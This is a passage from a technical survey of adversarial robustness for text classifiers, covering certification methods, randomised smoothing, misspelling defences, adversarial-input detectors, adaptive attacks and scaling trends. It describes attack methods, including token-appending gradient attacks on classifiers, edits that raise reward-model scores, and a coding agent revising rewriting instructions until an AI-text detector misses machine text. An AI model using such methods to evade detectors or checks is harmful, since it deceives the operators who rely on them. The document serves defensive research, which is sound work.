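Huang and colleagues used a tighter shape than the box because the box lets an attacker change every letter at once. They took each version of the text with a single change and moved it δ times as far from the original. The region between these points contains every text with up to δ changes. A network trained on the resulting bounds correctly labelled every permitted version for 73.1% of the film-review sentences with up to three changes, and for 87.1% of AG News items with up to two. Clean accuracy fell from 79.8% to 74.2% on the film reviews and from 89.5% to 87.6% on AG News.

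### Why the boxes grow too loose in a transformer

None of these networks is deep, and none uses contextual embeddings. Interval bounds treat every number as if it could vary independently, and the resulting error grows with depth. If x lies between −1 and 1 and a layer adds −0.5x to it, the result is 0.5x, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic treats x and −0.5x as independent and gives a range from −1.5 to 1.5, which is three times too wide. After twelve such layers, the range would be about 530,000 times too wide.

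Transformer layers are hard to certify because each adds its output to its input. Self-attention adds to the difficulty because it multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the altered text. Its sensitivity therefore has no fixed limit for unrestricted inputs. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT and obtained no usable certificate.

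Shi and colleagues published a tighter method for transformers in 2020. Instead of a fixed range, it gives each number an upper and a lower limit that are linear functions of the input. In the example above, the limits can record that the two terms share the same x, and the bound is exact. Products of queries and keys aren't linear, so the method encloses them between planes. For a query entry q between q_L and q_U and a key entry k between k_L and k_U, its upper plane is

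qk ≤ k_U q + q_L k − q_L k_U

The product qk is never greater than the plane k_U q + q_L k − q_L k_U, because (q − q_L)(k_U − k) can't be negative. If both entries lie between 0 and 2, the plane is 2q. At q = 0.5 and k = 2, it gives the exact product, 1. At q = 2 and k = 0.5, the product is also 1, but the plane gives 4.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, add a second plane, 2k in the example, that is tight where the first is loose. Any weighted average of the two planes is also a valid bound, so their program adjusts the weights by gradient descent until it certifies the text or runs out of steps. They tested ten models on 140 tasks each. The models were transformers with one, two, three or six layers, and TinyBERT, a four-layer compressed version of BERT. With one layer, the new bounds were about as good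 as those of Shi and colleagues, but they certified distances up to 3.6 times as large with six layers and up to about 2.7 times as large with TinyBERT.

This is the strongest of these results for bounds on transformer encoders, but it is far from a guarantee for BERT. The tests changed only one word at a time, and the models used a simplified normalisation step. The bounds certify a distance around that word's vector, not a number of synonyms, so a distance 3.6 times as large does not necessarily include another real word.

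### Voting over random variants

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. It makes many random variants of a text, classifies each with the same base classifier f, and returns the label that wins the vote:

g(x) = argmax_c P[f(T(x)) = c]

Here T(x) is a random variant of x, and g is the smoothed classifier. If an altered text produces nearly the same variants as the original, the vote can't change much, however f classifies each variant. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), a prediction is certified if the correct label keeps a probability of at least 0.5 in the worst case.

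*SAFER* (2020) replaces words with random synonyms. Suppose it draws a replacement for "soup" from "soup", "broth", "stew" and "chowder", and one for "broth" from "broth", "soup", "stew" and "bouillon". The lists share three of their four words, so changing "soup" to "broth" affects at most a quarter of the votes. If the attacker also changed a second word whose list overlaps 90% with its replacement's list, the limit would rise to 1 − 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.325. The winning label would then need a probability above 0.825. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) points out that the approach suits any architecture, including models with subword vocabularies.

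SAFER's guarantee requires the defender to know which synonyms the attacker may use. RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids this requirement by hiding most of the words in each variant of the text. An altered word can affect a variant only if it remains visible, so the guarantee doesn't depend on what the new word is.

Take a text of 40 words in which each variant shows 4 at random, and suppose that the attacker alters 2. The chance that a variant shows at least one altered word is

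Δ = 1 − (36 · 35) / (40 · 39) = 0.19

In the worst case, the classifier gives all those variants the correct label before the attack and a wrong label afterwards. The correct label therefore needs a probability above 0.5 + 0.19 = 0.69 on the original text. For h words with k visible and d altered, the general formula is Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

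RanMASK tightens this bound. The correct label can lose only votes that it had, and some variants showing an altered word may have voted for another label already. If β is the share of those variants that voted correctly, the loss is at most βΔ, and the condition becomes

p − βΔ > 0.5

where p is the correct label's probability on the original text. Zeng and colleagues found that β is usually close to p and use p in its place. The required probability for two altered words then falls from 0.69 to 0.62.

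| Words altered out of 40, with 4 visible | Δ | Probability needed, basic bound | Probability needed with β = p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Substituting p for β weakens the proof, however, because an attacker doesn't pick words at random. In the soup review, variants that show "delicious" will nearly always be classified as positive, so β is close to 1 for the very word an attacker would choose, and only the basic bound is safe in such cases.

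The formula is also why RanMASK hides so many words. When one word is altered, Δ equals the share of words left visible, and if that share is half or more, the basic bound can't certify anything. Zeng and colleagues report certificates against any change to 5 words for more than half of AG News items, and to 2 words for more than half of SST-2 sentences.

Text-CRS, from 2023, extends smoothing to inserted, deleted and reordered words. It represents each operation as a rearrangement of positions, a change to the word vectors, or both, and adds matching noise. For example, it shuffles the words at random to cover reordering. Accounting for position changes matters because an inserted word shifts every later word by one position, and a bound that compares texts position by position would count nearly all of those words as altered.

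### What smoothing costs

The operator has to estimate the vote from a sample of variants, so the certificate is statistical. If all n variants receive the same label, that label's true probability is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence. This lower limit is 0.65 for 16 variants, 0.93 for 100 and 0.993 for 1,000. With the basic bound, 16 unanimous predictions would therefore be too few to certify robustness to two altered words, and six altered words would take nearly 1,000 predictions, compared with one for an undefended classifier.

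In their 2021 benchmark, Li, Xu and colleagues tested both methods on BERT, using 100 variants per text on AG News and 16 on IMDB. They measured accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy. For the results in the table, the classifier averages its scores over the variants.

| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 10.3% |
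| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 91.5% | 39.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 92.3% | 22.0% |

SAFER barely lowers clean accuracy here. By contrast, *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER's accuracy falls from 96% to 82% in exchange for some robustness. That paper presents a competing method, but both results may be right, since a wider choice of random synonyms strengthens the certificate and also damages more texts. Its method smooths vectors inside the network instead of words, and reached a certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp against word substitutions.

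RanMASK's loss on AG News is surprisingly modest, given that the classifier receives only a tenth of the words. A few words are probably enough to recognise a sports report, and the classifier is trained on masked texts. Replacing words with random ones can be much more harmful than masking them, because the random words add false evidence. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) tested a classifier of combined text and images, whose accuracy fell from 100% to 75.7% when 10% of the tokens were replaced with random ones, and to 32.4% when 25% were replaced.

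Smoothing can make a classifier look much more robust to attack than it is. When Li, Xu and colleagues changed SAFER to count votes instead of averaging scores, its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 78.6%. The classifier assigns nearly all variants of a text the same label, so the vote counts give TextFooler as little guidance as an overconfident classifier's scores do. A certificate avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the attacker can see.

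### Certificates for character edits

Misspellings also insert and delete letters, so these certificates use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, limit how far a single edit can move the scores. Let m(x) be the gap between the highest score and the next. They train the network so that

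|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ d_lev(x, x′)

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* explains that LipsLev divides the output of each layer by the most that the layer can amplify a change, so each edit to the text can lower the gap between the top two label scores by at most 1. If the gap is 2.4, two edits leave a gap of at least 0.4, so the label can't change. One ordinary prediction gives both the label and the certificate, about 10,000 times faster than earlier methods.

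The guarantees cover only a few edits, though. On AG News, LipsLev certified 38.80% of the items against one edit and 13.93% against two. It also works only for convolutional networks.

Random deletion gives edit-distance certificates for any network, including a transformer. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes each token with probability p_del and takes a vote. Replacement is the worst kind of edit for this method because it removes an original token and adds a new one. If an attacker replaces r tokens, a variant deletes all of them with probability p_del^r, and is then no different from a variant of the original. The winning label, with probability p₁, is safe from the runner-up, with p₂, if

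p₁ − p₂ > 2 (1 − p_del^r)

With 90% of words deleted and class probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, the certificate covers up to six edits of any kind. But deleting 90% leaves about 2 words of a 20-word sentence and 21 words of an average IMDB review, so one rate can't suit both. *AdaptDel* (2025) lets the deletion rate vary between inputs.

Newer work also applies smoothing to large language models. *CluCERT* (2025) masks some words in an input and replaces them with similar ones before taking the vote. The compute needed for hundreds of predictions is harder to justify with a large language model than with a small encoder.

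### Changes outside the certified set

A certificate covers only the changes in A(x). The 74.2% that Jia and colleagues certified holds for eight neighbours per word from one set of vectors. The guarantee does not cover a ninth neighbour, a misspelling or an inserted word, and the certified reviews could be as vulnerable to these changes as any others. SAFER has the same weakness. Like DNE and ASCC, it did better when it used the attacker's synonym list, keeping 46.6% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News instead of 31.8%.

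A wider set, however, can include texts whose correct label is different. RanMASK and CERT-ED cover any new word, including one that reverses the meaning. A classifier certified against every one-word change to "The soup was good" would have to label "The soup was bad" positive too, so the certificate would prove that the classifier is wrong about some texts in the set. LipsLev can have the same problem when changing one letter produces a different word.

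How serious this is depends on the task. The topic of a news item rarely depends on five words out of 43, so a classifier can ignore any five and still be right. But the verdict in a short film review often depends on one or two words, and a classifier that labels such reviews correctly cannot have a large certified radius for them.

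## Detecting and cleaning adversarial inputs

An operator can also leave the classifier as it is and work on its input. A cleaning step tries to undo an attacker's edits before the classifier reads the text. A detector flags suspicious texts so that the operator can reject them, check them or classify them again.

### Normalising characters

The simplest cleaning step is to normalize unusual characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, defines a normal form called NFKC, which converts full-width and mathematical bold letters into ordinary ones. A word written in them then reaches the tokenizer in its usual spelling. NFKC doesn't change a Cyrillic "а", because that is a separate letter rather than a variant of the Latin "a". Replacing it requires a table of look-alikes, but applying the table everywhere would corrupt real Russian text. A program could apply the table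 only to words that mix alphabets, but it would then miss words made entirely of look-alikes.

A program can delete most invisible characters, but Persian spelling requires one of them and some flag emojis require others. Normalisation does not correct misspellings such as "delicoius", which contain only ordinary letters.

### Recognising misspelled words

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a word recogniser in front of the classifier. The recogniser is a small recurrent network that reads the whole sentence and predicts the intended word at each position. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so "delicoius" and "delicious" have the same representation. An added or missing letter changes the representation, and the network then has to infer the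 word from the rest of the sentence.

The recogniser has a vocabulary of only 10,000 words. When it can't identify a word, it can pass the word on unchanged, replace it with a neutral word such as "a", or use a second recogniser with a vocabulary of 78,000. In a test on film reviews with nearly every longer word misspelled, the version with the second recogniser got 6.9% of the words wrong, compared with 11.2% for an open-source spelling corrector.

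Pruthi and colleagues then attacked BERT on short film-review extracts. The attacker could make one edit inside one word of at least four letters, and tried every permitted edit until one flipped the predicted label. The attack cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the recogniser raised it back to 75%. When the attacker could only swap letters, accuracy was 88.3% with the recogniser and 69.2% with adversarial training. The corresponding figures were 81.1% and 63.6% when the attacker could only delete a letter, and 78.0% and 50.0% when they could only add one.

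The attack tries every permitted edit, so a cleverer search could not find a better single edit. But the permitted set is narrow and excludes changes to the first and last letters, which the recogniser relies on most. The character attack Charmer got past a spelling corrector once it no longer had to follow such rules.

A recogniser can also make few mistakes and still protect the classifier poorly. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity:

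S = average over sentences of (number of different outputs) / (number of permitted misspellings)

If 200 misspellings of a sentence produce only 10 different outputs, the sensitivity S is 0.05, and the attacker has 10 inputs to choose from instead of 200. Replacing every unknown word with the same neutral word leaves the attacker less choice than passing unknown words on unchanged, which gives each misspelling its own output, but it causes slightly more recognition errors (10.6% against 10.2%). The most robust systems combined low sensitivity with a low error rate.

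*Robust Encodings* (2020) uses a fixed function to map words and their likely misspellings to a small set of codes, and the classifier receives only the codes. The misspellings of a text then produce so few different inputs that a program can compute the accuracy on the worst of them, whatever search an attacker might use. But the classifier can't distinguish between words that share a code, as "now" and "not" might because each is a possible misspelling of the other.

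### Restoring replaced words

A program can detect a misspelled word by checking a dictionary, but it can recognise a substituted real word, such as "scrumptious", only from its context. DISP, a method from 2019, does this with two extra BERT-based models. One marks the words that an attacker seems to have changed, and the other estimates the original words.

*Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice* (Bao, Wang and Zhao, 2021) introduces ADFAR, which detects and cleans adversarial inputs without an extra model. ADFAR adds a second output layer to the classifier's encoder and trains that layer to distinguish ordinary texts from texts altered by TextFooler. If the layer classifies a text as ordinary, ADFAR keeps the classifier's first prediction. Otherwise it replaces about 30% of the words with random synonyms, beginning with rare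 words and favouring common synonyms, and classifies the result.

The table gives BERT's accuracy in their comparison. SAFER, the voting method that carries a guarantee, replaces words at random in every text.

| Defence | MR, clean | MR, TextFooler | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 16.9% | 92.4% | 12.4% |
| DISP | 82.0% | 42.2% | 91.7% | 82.0% |
| SAFER | 79.0% | 55.4% | 91.3% | 88.1% |
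| ADFAR | 86.6% | 66.0% | 92.8% | 89.2% |

Unnecessary repairs do the most harm to short sentences, and SAFER loses seven points of clean accuracy on MR. ADFAR avoids that loss by leaving most ordinary texts unchanged. Its accuracy under attack is harder to interpret because it was trained on TextFooler's adversarial examples and tested against the same attack. Bao and colleagues also chose a high replacement rate to confuse the attack's search, so part of the gain may come from giving the attack misleading scores. SAFER did far worse on IMDB in the 2021 benchmark by Li, Xu and colleagues, which used different attack limits and returned averaged scores.

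Diffusion models, which learn to reverse the gradual addition of noise, can also clean a text. A defence can add enough noise to the text's vectors to blur the attacker's edits, then use the model to remove it. Ideally this returns vectors typical of ordinary text, which is also the aim of Nguyen and Luu's projection. A defence can also apply this idea to the words themselves, by hiding some at random and using a language model to fill them in. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, count three diffusion-based defences for text classifiers.

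### How detectors work

Word-replacement attacks usually stop close to the decision boundary, so undoing even part of the edit tends to restore the original label, while a similar change to an ordinary text has little effect. Most detectors therefore alter the text and check how much the prediction changes.

**Frequent synonyms.** Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, found that the replacements chosen by the PWWS attack on IMDB were typically about 12 times rarer than the originals. Their detector, FGWS, reverses the pattern. It takes every word whose frequency in the training data is below a threshold δ and puts in its most frequent synonym. If X is the text, X′ the new version and y the label predicted for X, it flags the text when

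p_y(X) − p_y(X′) > γ

In one example, PWWS changed "smart" and "sweet" in a favourable review to "impertinent" and "odoriferous", and RoBERTa classified the result as negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS restored both words, which reduced the probability of "negative" to about 0.1%.

Mozes and colleagues chose γ so that the detector flagged at most 10% of the ordinary validation texts. On the IMDB test set, it caught between 76.4% and 92.0% of the adversarial texts, depending on the attack, with 9.3% false alarms. On the short sentences of SST-2, it caught between 57.0% and 74.7%, with 11.4% false alarms.

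Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, make 25 copies of a text and replace 60% of the words in each (80% on IMDB) with random synonyms, leaving the most frequent words unchanged. They add up the classifier's scores for the copies and take the label with the highest total. If it differs from the original prediction, they flag the text and use the new label as the correction. For BERT under TextFooler, using the voted label raised accuracy from 61.3% to 92.5% on AG News and from 9.5% to 89.1% on IMDB, and changed accuracy on clean text by at most 0.3 points. The method has no adjustable threshold, so an operator can't trade missed attacks against false alarms, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate.

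**Unusual embeddings.** RDE, from 2022, estimates how densely the embeddings of ordinary texts fill each part of the embedding space and flags a text whose embedding lies in a sparse part. It makes no changes to the text, but the defender needs access to the model's internal vectors.

WDR (2022) deletes each word in turn, as TextFooler does when it ranks words, and records how the classifier's scores change. A second classifier, trained on known attacks, uses these changes to predict whether the text is adversarial. This takes one query per word.

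**Masking the odd words.** The newest of these methods is RTD-Guard, by Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026). It uses ELECTRA, an encoder that, like DeBERTaV3, learned to detect replaced tokens. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens that ELECTRA rates most likely to be replacements and flags the text if

(p_y(X) − p_y(X masked))² > 0.09

which means a change in confidence of more than 0.3. In one news item, an attack had turned a "fraud squad chief" into a "hoax battalion leiter", and BERT moved the item from technology to world news with a probability of 0.54. After masking, BERT gave technology 0.96, which leaves at most 0.04 for world news. The squared change is at least 0.25, well above the threshold.

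Zhu and colleagues compared the detectors on stored adversarial texts that fool BERT. The table shows the share each detector caught on AG News, with its threshold set to allow 10% false alarms. It also shows how long each took to process 2,444 texts, which took BERT alone 8.9 seconds. The stricter TextFooler is Morris and colleagues' version, which has tighter limits.

| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | Stricter TextFooler | Seconds |
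|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under GPT-2 | 69.5% | 66.2% | 23.0% | 31.4% | 123 |
| FGWS | 82.4% | 91.0% | 65.0% | 64.1% | 78 |
| RDE | 95.8% | 89.7% | 89.6% | 92.2% | 64 |
| WDR | 96.5% | 94.2% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 384 |
| RTD-Guard | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 100% | 35 |

FGWS does poorly against BAE, probably because BAE's replacements tend to be common words. The stricter TextFooler helps test whether a detector is only picking up bad English. Perplexity and FGWS both become much less effective against it, but RTD-Guard does not. Replacing the masked words with a language model's suggestions did not consistently improve on leaving them masked, so which words the defence neutralises seems to matter more than how it neutralises them.

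All these attacks replace words. The results are no evidence about misspellings, inserted phrases or full rewrites.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Test sets often contain as many adversarial texts as ordinary ones, but an operator may receive very few attacks. Suppose a service handles 100,000 messages a day, 1 in 1,000 of which is adversarial, and its detector catches 95% of adversarial messages but wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones.

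| | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 100 | 95 |
| Ordinary | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,090 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged messages, or 1.9%, are attacks. In general, if r is the share of adversarial texts, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

r d / (r d + (1 − r) f)

At the 10% false-alarm rate in the detector comparison, only about 1% of flagged inputs in this example would be attacks, even if the detector caught every attack. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

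The F1 score hides this problem. It combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, so it depends on the proportion of texts that are adversarial. The same detector would score 0.95 on a test set that is half adversarial and 0.04 on the messages above.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the system does with flagged texts. Blocking 5,000 legitimate messages a day would be unacceptable for most services, and checking them by hand would be expensive. ADFAR and the voting method instead classify flagged texts again, so a false alarm does harm only if the new label is wrong. This explains how they can keep their accuracy on clean texts.

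### Attacks that take the defence into account

In most of these tests, the attack edits the text until it fools the classifier, and the detector is applied only afterward. A real attacker would notice that some messages fail and switch to an adaptive attack, which accepts an edit only if the edited text gets past the whole system.

Wang and colleagues ran such a test on AG News, though with a small convolutional network instead of BERT. The table gives the system's accuracy, including the labels it corrected. Without a defence, accuracy under the same attacks was between 25% and 44%.

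| Attack | FGWS, ordinary → adaptive attack | Vote, ordinary → adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack | 76.2% → 48.3% | 84.1% → 83.3% |
| PWWS | 75.8% → 45.4% | 85.1% → 81.4% |
| Particle swarm | 76.2% → 42.7% | 86.8% → 84.8% |
| TextFooler | 77.5% → 50.7% | 86.0% → 85.0% |
| Maheshwary and colleagues' label-only attack | 80.0% → 50.9% | 88.1% → 89.4% |

FGWS loses most of its benefit, presumably because the attacks switch to common words. But it still leaves the attacker fewer words to choose from. When Mozes and colleagues allowed only replacements as frequent as the originals, the attacks became much less successful. Even a detector that an attacker can evade may therefore make attacks harder.

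The adaptive attacks barely weaken the vote, either because the vote is robust or because the attacks were too weak to test it. The vote draws new synonyms for every query, so random variation in the scores may mislead the attacker's search, as with Nguyen and Luu's projection. An attacker who knew this could repeat each query and average the results, or keep only edits that work against many random draws, but the paper reports no such attack. An adaptive attacker could also reuse the ordinary attack's texts, so a well-designed adaptive attack should do at least as much damage as the ordinary one. The adaptive attacks in the paper did little more damage than that, and the label-only attack did slightly less, though that difference could be due to chance.

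Zhu and colleagues did not test RTD-Guard against an adaptive attack. ELECTRA is public, so an attacker could run it too and reject any replacement it flags as suspicious, which would leave fewer replacements to choose from. The attacker could also use up the five masks by adding a few odd but harmless words, though the text would then read more strangely. Without a test, we can't know how much either tactic would lower the detection rate.

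Diffusion-based defences may also be vulnerable to attacks that account for the cleaning step. Researchers who attack image classifiers can compute gradients back through that step, one segment at a time, and Alotaibi and Ahmed list this among the methods that could be adapted to text. TextFooler ignores the cleaning step, so good results against it would be no evidence that a defence can withstand this gradient-based attack.

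The evidence for misspelling defences is stronger. The word recogniser was tested against every permitted single edit, and the accuracy of robust encodings was computed for the worst permitted misspelling. Both results hold only for the edits their designers allowed.

### Detectors that learn from incoming texts

An adaptive attacker has the advantage of moving last, since it can experiment while the detector stays fixed. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) try to give the defender that advantage. They study classifiers that distinguish machine-written from human-written text, where the attacker disguises machine-written text without changing its true label.

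To disguise machine-written scientific abstracts, a coding agent wrote instructions for rewriting them, applied the instructions to 15 examples, checked the detector's predictions and revised the instructions until the detector classified most of the results as human-written. Against Pangram, a commercial detector, this took ten sets of instructions. Pangram detected 96% of ordinary machine-written abstracts but 27% of disguised ones.

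Their defence, test-time adaptation, updates a detector with the unlabelled texts that users submit. They trained DistilBERT on known human writing and on an unlabelled mixture of human-written and machine-written sentences. The training procedure estimates what share of the mixture is human-written, sets aside the sentences that look most human, and treats the rest as machine-written. The adapted detector caught 93.3% of the disguised text.

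Both figures give the share of disguised text caught, but they are not directly comparable. Pangram judged whole abstracts because it is unreliable on single sentences, while DistilBERT judged single sentences. The false-alarm rates probably differ too. Pangram's average accuracy over the two classes was 63.5%, which implies that it flagged almost no human writing.

A later round gives a fairer comparison. Ren and colleagues attacked two versions of DistilBERT. The conventional version, retrained on labelled texts from earlier rounds, caught 49.2% of newly disguised sentences, while the version with test-time adaptation caught 99%. Their average accuracies (69.3% and 94.4%) imply that both wrongly flagged about 10% of human writing, so the gain does not come from more false alarms. But Ren and colleagues had designed the disguise against the adaptive detector as it was before it learned from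 the new texts, and without that update they could defeat it too.

The method depends on disguised texts having something in common, as they do when one set of instructions produces thousands of them. Three quarters of the sentences in the unlabelled training mixture were machine-written, although Ren and colleagues found that a fairly small amount of newly disguised text was enough. A TextFooler attack on a single review would give the detector much less to learn from, and nobody has yet shown that adaptation helps in that case. Because the detector learns from submitted texts, attackers could also shift its decision boundary by submitting misleading ones. Ren and colleagues acknowledged this risk but did not test it.

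## Model size and the balance between attack and defence

Nearly all the encoders tested so far have fewer than 600 million parameters, and there is little sign that the larger ones are more robust. This matters because an operator could solve the problem by switching to a larger model if small size is the cause. BGE-M3 has five times as many parameters as BERT, but the two did equally badly on SST-2 under TextFooler in Wang and Lin's benchmark. BGE-M3 did better than BERT under TextBugger, keeping 38.0% accuracy, but DeBERTa kept 39.7% with a third of BGE-M3's parameters.

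### Classifiers from 8 million to 14 billion parameters

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested a much wider range of sizes in two families of language models, Pythia (2023) and the stronger Qwen2.5 (2024). They replaced each model's last layer, which predicts the next token, with a classification layer and fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples per task. The Pythia classifiers have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 classifiers have between 0.5 billion and 14 billion. All the Pythia models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so they differ mainly in size.

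Unlike BERT, these models read from left to right, so each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Only the last token's vector can depend on the whole text, and classifiers built on these models normally use it. Added text can change the vectors of the words after it but not those before it, whereas in BERT it can change all of them.

Two of the tasks were spam detection and IMDB reviews. Two more asked which of two chatbot conversations was more helpful or more harmless. The last two were artificial: checking whether two passwords match and deciding which of two words is longer. Three attacks appended tokens to the text:

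- RandomToken appends ten random tokens and keeps drawing new sets until the label flips or the budget runs out.
- Greedy coordinate gradient search, which checks the replacements that the gradient suggests, optimises ten appended tokens.
- BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time. A small language model proposes the tokens, and the attack keeps the seven most damaging strings at each step.

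The appended text is mostly nonsense, so the correct label should stay the same. The artificial tasks include instructions to ignore anything after the second word or password. For the other tasks, Howe and colleagues checked a random sample by hand.

### Success rates by size

On IMDB reviews, ten steps of gradient search succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and under 20% of the time against the largest. The largest model was also more accurate on unaltered reviews (95.5% compared with 86.1%). It therefore still labelled about three quarters of all reviews correctly under attack, while the smallest got almost none right.

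On spam, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word-length task. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones were somewhat harder to fool on IMDB and on harmlessness, but not on spam. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's very large training set, much of it text written by larger models, narrows the difference in robustness between smaller and larger models.

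Clean accuracy may be part of the explanation. The smallest Pythia model already classified 98% of ordinary emails correctly, so the larger ones had little left to learn about the task. The results on the chatbot conversations are harder to interpret, because clean accuracy was only about 60% to 70% and guessing would give 50%. Many of the predictions that an attack flipped may have been correct by chance.

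The effect of attack compute was much more regular. If ρ is the success rate and κ the compute spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a log κ + b

With a = 1, doubling the compute doubles the odds of success, so a 10% success rate becomes 18%. A classifier that resists a short attack may therefore fail against a longer one. Larger Pythia models took more steps to fool, while Qwen2.5 models took a similar number at every size. In both families, each step took more compute against a larger model because the attack has to run the model.

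### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round they attacked the current model on 200 training texts, added the altered texts to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the original training set. They also lengthened the attack over the rounds, because a short attack soon stopped finding errors.

After five rounds of adversarial training, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved. Adversarial training was a far more reliable defence than size alone. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute overall because each round required more. Models that were harder to fool before adversarial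 training remained so afterwards, but their advantage did not grow.

Training against gradient search also protected models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack. Changing the position of the added tokens mattered more than changing the attack. When the attacker inserted the tokens nine tenths of the way through the text, the large Pythia models kept most of their robustness on spam, while the small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably protected when the tokens came at the start.

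One possible reason is that a model can learn to ignore odd text near the end, since the words before it keep their vectors. That would not help against text at the start, which can disturb everything after it. The evidence is thin, because Howe and colleagues tested text at the start with only one training run per model. Attacks at the start take a lot of computation because the program can't reuse its earlier calculations for the unchanged words. If the explanation is right, BERT could not use this easy solution at either end of the text.

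### A power law for attack and defence

An operator who can spend more on training may face an attacker who can also spend more. Let D be the compute that the defender spends on adversarial training, and A the compute that the attacker then needs per text to reach a fixed success rate. Howe and colleagues used a rate of 2%. Plotted on logarithmic scales, their results lie roughly on straight lines, which correspond to a power law:

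A = c Dˢ

The exponent s is the slope of the line, and c depends on the model. The table uses invented values, c = 1 and s = 0.5.

| Defender's compute, D | Attacker's compute for the same success rate, A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 |
| 64 | 8 |

Each time the defender quadruples its compute, the attacker only has to double its own to keep the same success rate. If both double their compute, the attacker needs only 1.4 times its previous amount to maintain that rate, and the remainder raises it. With a slope of 1, the attacker would have to double its compute whenever the defender did, just to keep the same success rate. On spam, the slope was below 1 for every size of Pythia, and it was even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

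The defender trains the model once to protect every text, whereas A is the compute needed to attack a single text, so a slope below 1 does not mean that the attacker uses less compute in total. At a success rate of 2%, an attacker must attack about 50 texts to get one success. This matters to an attacker who needs many different texts to succeed, but less to a spammer, who can send one successful message a million times.

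### Why larger models might favour the defender

The lines for larger models lie further up and to the left, so the attacker needs more compute for a given amount of defence compute. The formula's c grows with model size. Howe and colleagues argue that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large, adversarially trained model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

Suppose that the defender switches to a model ten times as large and spends ten times as much on adversarial training. With s = 0.5, the extra training multiplies the attacker's cost by √10, or about 3.2. If the larger model also doubles c, the attacker's cost rises by a factor of 6.3, less than the defender's tenfold increase. If it quadruples c, the attacker's cost rises by a factor of 12.6 and the defender gains ground. The defender breaks even if c rises by a factor of 10^(1−s), or about 3.2, for every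 tenfold increase in model size. A larger model can therefore shift the balance in the defender's favour even though the slope for each model stays below 1.

The argument depends on the trend continuing well beyond 12 billion parameters and on attackers not finding a more efficient search. Defenders might also find one. Howe and colleagues point out that perturbing a model's internal vectors could produce training examples with less compute than gradient search over tokens.

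It also assumes that the attacker supplies the compute to run the target model. When an attacker queries a hosted classifier, the operator supplies most of it, and an attacker who uses a transfer attack can run a small substitute instead. For these attackers, a larger target takes more resources to attack only if it requires more queries or resists transferred texts better.

The calculation also leaves out the compute needed for ordinary use. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the largest Pythia classifier needs about 100 times as much compute as BERT for every message. An operator could instead use that compute to give a smaller model more adversarial training, or for the many votes that randomised smoothing requires.

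### Scoring models

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) found that reward models, a related kind of model that scores the quality of a chatbot's answers, did not become steadily more robust with size. The attacks edit a worse answer in up to 512 steps until it scores higher than a better one, and the edited text does not have to be readable. A separate test inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer, and the attack succeeds if the score rises at all.

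Tamber and colleagues ran these tests on three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, which to their knowledge had received no adversarial training. The table shows success rates.

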